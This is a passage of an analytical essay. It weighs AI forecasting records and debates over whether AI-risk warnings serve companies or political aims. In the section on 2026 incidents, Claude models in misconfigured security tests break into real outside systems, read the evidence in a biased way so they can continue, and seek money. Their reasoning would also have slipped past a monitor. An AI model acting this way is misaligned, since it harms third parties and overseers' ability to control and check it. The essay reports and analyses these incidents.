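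| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI progress would keep its recent pace or return to an older, slower trend, so he often guessed halfway between them. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, but he had expected something more like 12%.

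Todd's scorecard probably makes cautious forecasters look worse than they were, because he marked forecasts for the end of 2026 in October. AI had already exceeded many of them, so he could count those as too low, but he could count hardly any as too high because AI still had until the end of December to reach them. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue may still prove too high.

Forecasters overestimated some things, including AI's progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. In one 2025 survey they expected a top score of 88% by the end of that year, but the best score was 81%. An analyst at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found this "slightly puzzling". Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or the wider economy so far.

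Still, these results count against the view that the movement's talk of rapid progress is hype. If ideology or money led people to exaggerate how fast AI would improve, their forecasts should have been too high. Todd expected more progress than most people did, but he still greatly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming.

### How long a task AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by timing skilled people on a task and then giving the same task to a model. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Public models now have time horizons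 of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Outsiders have found some weaknesses in this measurement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models are now well past the thirty-minute mark, so this effect can't explain their recent gains.

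*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested the effect of errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

The trend's implications are less clear for work that nobody can grade automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

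Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of eighteen months if real work simply lags behind the benchmark. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, so the delay would grow every month.

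Even people who work with these measurements struggle to predict them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. By November the longest was 27 hours. The newer tasks make the comparison inexact, but her original guess now looks more accurate than she judged it to be in that article.

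### "AI 2027" and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about the next few years, with many numbers that readers could check. In the story, AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later, so each of them thought it would probably take longer.

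Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, assessed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% after more data arrived. At 65%, the advance that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Different ways of averaging their results gave figures from 58% to 84%, and they led with one near the bottom of that range, which suggests that they were not trying to make their forecast look good.

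AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Its published graph of coding time horizons also contained a mistake. AI progressed at 1.04 times the expected pace when measured against a central path from the forecast's model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown by the line on the graph. The lower figure is the fairer one for a public forecast, because readers saw the line on the graph.

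The group has repeatedly moved its dates, both later and earlier, whereas Heaven had criticised believers for always finding a later date. After the group moved its dates later during 2025, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) left the dates almost unchanged. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

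Their main reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Because speed-ups multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive.

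This is weak support for such a large revision. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed would not surprise it. At the bottom of that range, the part due to AI would be 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, which is what the forecasters assume for May 2026. In that case AI would not have sped up research any further over the summer. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report came out.

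### The sceptics' forecasts

People who said that language models would stall also made forecasts. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. A year later, GPT-4 could easily answer such questions. Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Few readers of that title would have expected the progress of the next four years, though Marcus can fairly reply that he was writing about reliability and that chatbots still make things up.

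Sceptics' predictions have fared worst in mathematics. Todd recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that followed, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. By October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Almost nobody had expected this. Todd had given only a 7% chance to such a result by the end of 2027.

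Marcus also calls extinction by 2030 a fantasy. He may well be right, since the ability to prove theorems falls far short of the ability to kill everyone. But his confident dismissals of claims about AI are now weaker evidence than they were in 2025.

Some sceptics made predictions about business instead. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms were turning to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu points out that Meta's revenue rose by 22% in both 2024 and 2025, reaching $201 billion. Luu has checked the predictions of both Kurzweil and Zitron and found both unreliable, so these checks don't show that either optimists or pessimists about technology are better at forecasting.

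The sceptics have been right about other things. Those who doubted Musk's and Altman's predictions for 2025 were correct. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models did poorly on METR's more open-ended tasks. Many critics of the movement never predicted that AI would stall. Gebru and Torres's argument about the movement's ideology, for example, doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

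### What the 2026 incidents confirm

A person could correctly predict how fast AI would progress but be wrong about whether the resulting systems would follow instructions. The best evidence on the second question comes from four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described an exercise without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

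In July, Anthropic said that these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after its researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. In the worst case, the model behaved almost the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when they made this unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and had recklessly pursued the task even when it might do harm.

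These incidents confirm part of what the movement has warned about. In the worst one, the model looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed, a small example of the resource-seeking that the argument for AI risk predicts. A monitoring program that read the model's reasoning would also have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. This makes it harder to maintain that engineers can simply give a system limits and watch whether it keeps to them.

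But the models' task was to break into a computer, so even someone who had never heard of AI risk might have expected them to do so. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide their actions. In some cases the models tried to stop. This behavior does not resemble a plot to take over, and it does not support the claim that AI systems will develop lasting goals of their own.

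The incidents also don't show how common such behaviour is. A search of 481 million records of model activity found nothing else as serious, but very few of those models would have had the same opportunity. When Anthropic recreated the worst situation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic examining its own products, though the company admitted to something worse than it had first claimed. METR is now investigating independently.

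Gebru and Torres also deserve some credit, because the incidents fit their argument about testing systems that have no defined job. Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and could not be solved within its limits, and they had not revealed behaviour this serious.

### From speed to extinction

How much should all this change someone's estimate of the chance of extinction? Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance of extremely powerful AI by some date, a 20% chance that such AI would be badly out of control, and a 10% chance that humanity would not survive if it were. The chance of extinction by this route is

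0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.6%.

If rapid progress raises the first figure to 90%, the result triples to 1.8%. Raising the first figure alone can't take the result above 2%, because that figure can't exceed 100%. Incidents like Anthropic's are evidence about the second figure, and doubling that as well would bring the result to 3.6%. Neither kind of evidence changes the third figure much, because it depends on what people and governments would do in a crisis that hasn't happened.

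The figures may also depend on one another. Fast progress would raise the second figure because it leaves less time to make systems safe. Early incidents that do little harm may frighten companies into fixing the problem, which would lower the second figure.

When the tournament's organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI, or something equally transformative, would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. AI has since advanced much faster than they forecast, so by their own reasoning they should now be more worried. But the AI specialists estimated 3% even without that assumption, so most of the remaining disagreement must be about what powerful AI would do. Success in predicting benchmark scores doesn't settle that disagreement.

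Forecasts of catastrophe itself are almost impossible to score. In November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that AI might take over within six to twelve months, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of a takeover in the coming year at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. If none happens, both will have expected that result, and it favours the sceptic by only 0.999 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1 to one. If both repeated their forecasts every year, it would take 29 years without a takeover to favour the sceptic by twenty to one.

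## Whether the warnings serve companies or political aims

Forecasts of extinction are almost impossible to check, so many people judge the warnings by asking who gains from them. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, since several of the people who issue the warnings run companies that sell AI. Some of their opponents also sell it, and others want to win elections. Nobody can observe a motive directly, but the actions of companies and officials can make some explanations of their motives more plausible than others.

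### Three ways a warning could pay

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by Alexander, describes three versions of the charge. One is that warnings advertise the product, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of handling a company's paperwork. Quartz interpreted a January 2026 essay by Amodei partly in this way, calling it a "positioning statement". The essay uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" twelve times. The phrase refers to millions of systems smarter than Nobel laureates, a prospect that would interest investors as well as worry military leaders.

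Another version of the criticism is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, since a newspaper that covers the end of the world has less room for stories about plagiarism or water use. The most popular version is that the warnings help companies achieve regulatory capture, by getting rules that suit them and shut out their rivals. A government that thinks AI is too dangerous for most people to build might allow only a few large, well-connected companies to do so.

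Each version predicts different behaviour. A company that only wanted to advertise would talk about the danger and resist any rule that slowed its sales. If it wanted to capture its regulator, it would ask for strict rules that it could meet and smaller companies couldn't. If it wanted to distract people, it would discuss extinction and say little about anything else.

### Alexander's replies

Alexander considers all three versions "clearly false". He replies first that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites surveys of mostly academic researchers, as well as people who left the companies. Paul Christiano quit OpenAI in 2021 to start a safety nonprofit, and later gave a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI, though refusing could have cost him $2 million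 in shares.

These examples refute the idea that companies invented the fear and only their employees share it. They don't show that outsiders are "just as" worried, because Alexander gives no figure for company staff to compare with the one for academics. They also don't show why executives repeat the warnings. An AI company can exploit a fear that other people hold sincerely, just as a lock manufacturer can use accurate burglary statistics to sell locks.

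Kokotajlo's case, however, counts against the advertising theory. If OpenAI wanted the world to hear that its technology might kill everyone, it had little reason to make a former employee choose between keeping his shares and being free to say so. But non-disparagement agreements cover every kind of criticism, so OpenAI may not have been thinking about extinction when it asked for one.

Alexander's second reply is that the leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, he debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others who feared superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories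 that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

Amodei's shares in Anthropic can't have caused a fear he had years before the company existed, but they could affect what he does about it now. Someone who has long feared a race may decide that racing is acceptable if the right company is ahead, and owning part of that company makes this conclusion more attractive. Hedley's story, which comes from one side of an old quarrel, also suggests that commercial ambition already conflicted with caution inside OpenAI, so evidence that Amodei was sincere doesn't establish that his colleagues were.

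The last reply is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells people its product might kill them invites regulation, lawsuits and hostile politicians. Some of this has happened. In September 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that attacks by the president's allies were worrying for investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Meanwhile, the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft are trying to make people more hopeful about AI, which would be odd if fear helped sell it.

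Still, companies sometimes follow foolish strategies, and harm to a company in 2026 doesn't show what its executives expected in 2023. When a company calls its product dangerous, a senator may also want to regulate it while a talented engineer may want to work there. Alexander has a strong case against the claim that the warnings are merely a plot, but a much weaker one against the claim that commercial interests influence when and how executives give them.

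### Whether fear of extinction displaces other worries

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into three steps. A critic who blames talk of extinction for a surge of hype and investment has to show that the surge happened, that the talk caused it, and that the surge drew attention away from present harms. The second step is doubtful because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. The investment may instead have caused the worry by making people expect faster progress.

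Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about AI's other harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

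In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about catastrophic risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

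The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about catastrophic risks, compared with the control group. The earlier result comes from February for the questions about capability and from May for the other two:

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier result | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
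| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 matches the distraction theory's prediction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone could produce three or four apparent discoveries. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In June, with a larger sample, the figure rose slightly, but the change was indistinguishable from zero. Half of the participants in May were British and all of those in June were American, so the two results could conceivably reflect a national difference, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

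The two increases in the top row remained significant after the correction, as did the February increase in AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms. Distraction would have produced the opposite of that February result. Participants also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential catastrophe. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs.

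The experiments can't show what years of such headlines do to institutions. A participant can rate every danger higher, but legislatures have limited time for hearings and regulators have limited staff. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple theory about individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and what regulators pay attention to.

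Those effects are harder to measure because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The largest funder of AI safety also funds global health, so without the warnings it might have spent the same money on malaria nets rather than on research into discrimination. A legislator who became interested in AI because of warnings about extinction might go on to investigate surveillance, or might not. Researchers could study this by comparing how much time different legislatures gave to present harms before and after the warnings became prominent.

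### A resignation and a call to slow down

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote on Twitter that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His posts were seen by 100 million people, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report that Fortune carried two days after he resigned. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars.

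Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His reply would make poor advertising, because a company selling its caution would want to tell customers that it had the danger under control. But Hubinger is an employee, and his candour doesn't establish what Anthropic's directors want.

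Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). This makes its caution look less firm, since such a pledge best tests a company's commitment when it is hard to keep. Dropping it suggests that competition was affecting Anthropic's decisions, although a company could also do so because it sincerely believes that stopping alone would just let a less careful rival take the lead.

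The weekend after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer, and that efforts to prevent harm needed time to catch up. He listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption alongside the loss of control, so he wasn't using extinction to avoid discussing all other risks. He also acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

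### Who would gain from a slower race

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doesn't want him in charge of the remedy. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, has recently become profitable and is telling investors about a $30 trillion market. His argument doesn't depend on Amodei being dishonest, because even an honest person can be a poor choice to regulate his own company.

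Slowing everyone down could help the leader. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both halve their pace, the rival will need a year to reach the point where the leader is today. The leader would have more time for safety research, but also more time to sell a better product than anyone else.

The result changes if the rule covers only some companies. If the leader halves its pace while a foreign rival six months behind continues at full speed, the rival will catch up in a year. A company hoping to protect its lead should therefore want a slowdown that binds all its competitors. Anyone worried about reckless competitors should want the same, so the request alone doesn't show whether a company's motive is selfish or public-spirited.

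The costs a rule imposes are more revealing. If compliance costs each developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion loses 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million loses half. A rule that applies only to the most powerful models, or charges more for larger ones, would be much less useful for shutting out small competitors. Legislators can check a bill for these features without having to guess anyone's motives.

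Altman's and Musk's support also complicates the theory. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, so a plot to preserve Anthropic's lead shouldn't have appealed to Altman. All three men might still gain if the rules kept everyone else out. Mathur (2026) raises this possibility in *P(doom)*, a student newspaper article, and worries that strict rules could exclude small and open models from data centres and leave a few companies too big to fail.

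Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) gives a libertarian version of the complaint, arguing that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated. This argument is about effects, so it doesn't depend on a conspiracy. It may also be the most useful form of the capture charge, since rules that entrench a few companies would be harmful whether their supporters acted from greed or fear.

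In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He argued that the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, so the odds are not fixed. This is probably true, and it is also the premise a careful AI company needs to justify its existence. Readers can accept it and still ask who should decide whether the company is being careful enough.

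### The campaign against the warnings

Coxon's resignation also provoked a backlash. Johnston, with help from AI tools, collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Each had been around for a long time and surged immediately after Coxon's announcement.

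Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, which doesn't disclose its donors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helps fund some of this advocacy, also took part. Johnston concludes that the critics' accusation of a paid influence campaign applies as much to them as to the people they accuse.

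The ties are good evidence that people with money at stake promoted the backlash, but they don't prove central coordination. A resignation that dominated the news would lead opponents of regulation to speak up at the same time even if they never consulted one another. Johnston searched for attacks on AI safety, so his collection can't show whether the other side used similar tactics. He acknowledges that some of the most energetic attackers had no known link to the industry. A few were left-wing commentators who see the fear of AI as industry hype.

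An account linked to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, joined in that month with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) confirmed the post in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) identifies the account as @DoWCTO, a handle that seems to refer to the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump told Jensen Huang that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax".

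These attacks affected who makes policy. *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump appointed Michael as one of three vice chairs of his AI task force.

A memo that circulated in the White House in September went further than the slogan. Curi and Caputo report that its author, a political adviser to Trump, accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and machines over Americans. The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement. Both have denied being effective altruists, although Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement. Ord and MacAskill have a far better claim to have founded it. The adviser also mentioned abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, but did not directly connect abortion or veganism to Dario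 Amodei.

In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) interprets the administration's attacks on effective altruists as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it turns into law. That fits the timing, since the administration opposed new rules and feared losing ground to China. Officials may also sincerely dislike effective altruists, about 70% of whom lean left, according to a 2024 survey, and many of whom care about the welfare of shrimp. The attacks don't address whether an advanced system would resist being switched off, and they provide almost no evidence about it, because either motive would have given officials reason to attack whether or not the danger was real.

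### "Not a safe AI company"

By late October, people worried about AI were arguing publicly over whether to work on it. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) coined the term SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the view that companies should stop building dangerous AI and employees should quit, whatever their competitors do. Alexander would prefer a global pause. But if governments can't agree on one, he wants companies that take safety seriously to be as far ahead as possible. They could then study very advanced systems and release a superintelligence only when a less careful company was about to overtake them.

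This plan gives Alexander a stake in the reputation of safety-minded companies, though not necessarily a financial one. That stake is relevant when he defends those companies against the charge of plotting, but it doesn't undermine his documents about Amodei's past, which readers can check.

Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He agreed that a global pause might fail and that people should prepare for that. But he thought public resignations helped raise the alarm. Even without a pause, he thought they would probably do more good than harm if people didn't take the approach to extremes.

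Vitalik Buterin (2026) raised a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has admired Alexander since he was a teenager. He found Alexander's fallback plan far wiser in tone than an openly nationalist call for America to dominate AI, but the same in substance, because in both "we are the good guys" and must therefore build powerful AI first.

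Buterin's comparison goes too far if the careful company uses its lead for safety, which a company that only wanted to win would not do. But outsiders can't verify that intention in advance, because until the lead is used, a sincere company and a cynical one could behave almost identically, and both would say they had to stay in front.

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Safety researchers and accelerationists both signed, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

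The statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI safety community does marketing for AI companies. The same nonprofit had organised the 2023 warning about extinction that Anthropic's chief executive signed. But the number of signatures is weak evidence of the danger, because people could sign for opposite reasons. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might object to the race to build it. Pinker, who thinks most doom scenarios are preposterous, can agree that a company's actions contradict its stated beliefs without sharing them.

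The organisers may have interests too. The Center for AI Safety's director advises xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and the statement appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Those facts are a reason to check the accusation carefully, but Anthropic's abandonment of its pledge is documented.

### Different uses for the same label

Effective altruism has critics on the left as well as in the White House. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Trump's adviser accuses it of caring too much about foreigners and animals. Both criticisms could be partly true, since a rich donor might use charity to justify a fortune and also give generously to people abroad.

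Left-wing critics mostly want governments and workers to have more power over technology companies. Voters who believe an ideology serves billionaires may be more willing to support regulating AI. Accelerationists want fewer restrictions, so they call their opponents a cult. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says a "Doomer Industrial Complex" would make America less competitive. Officials can use the label to present a dispute about AI as one about patriotism, which is easier to explain in an election year.

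Many of these critics have something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, Nvidia sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown, and politicians want votes. Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company and who called effective altruists' claims about AI safety "bullshit".

The lawyer Matthew Butterick has a different interest. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) complains that fears of malignant AI, which he calls the "Skynet fallacy", don't help anyone find realistic policies. He helped to bring the first lawsuits against companies that trained AI on other people's work, and he represents plaintiffs in eight of the 142 such cases in the United States. Public attention to copyright would presumably suit his clients better than attention to extinction. He discloses all this, and he doesn't claim that AI is harmless. He thinks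 a catastrophe is more likely to come from systems that fail to do what people intended than from systems with malicious aims of their own.

Jaan Tallinn has the opposite conflict of interest. He has spent years funding warnings about AI, but could make a fortune when Anthropic sells its shares. Mathur quotes him as saying he invests "because I'm terrified AI will kill us all", and is inclined to believe him. Tallinn's shares are a reason to check his claims about Anthropic, just as Butterick's cases are a reason to check his claims about copyright. Finding out which of them is right about the danger would still require examining the AI systems.
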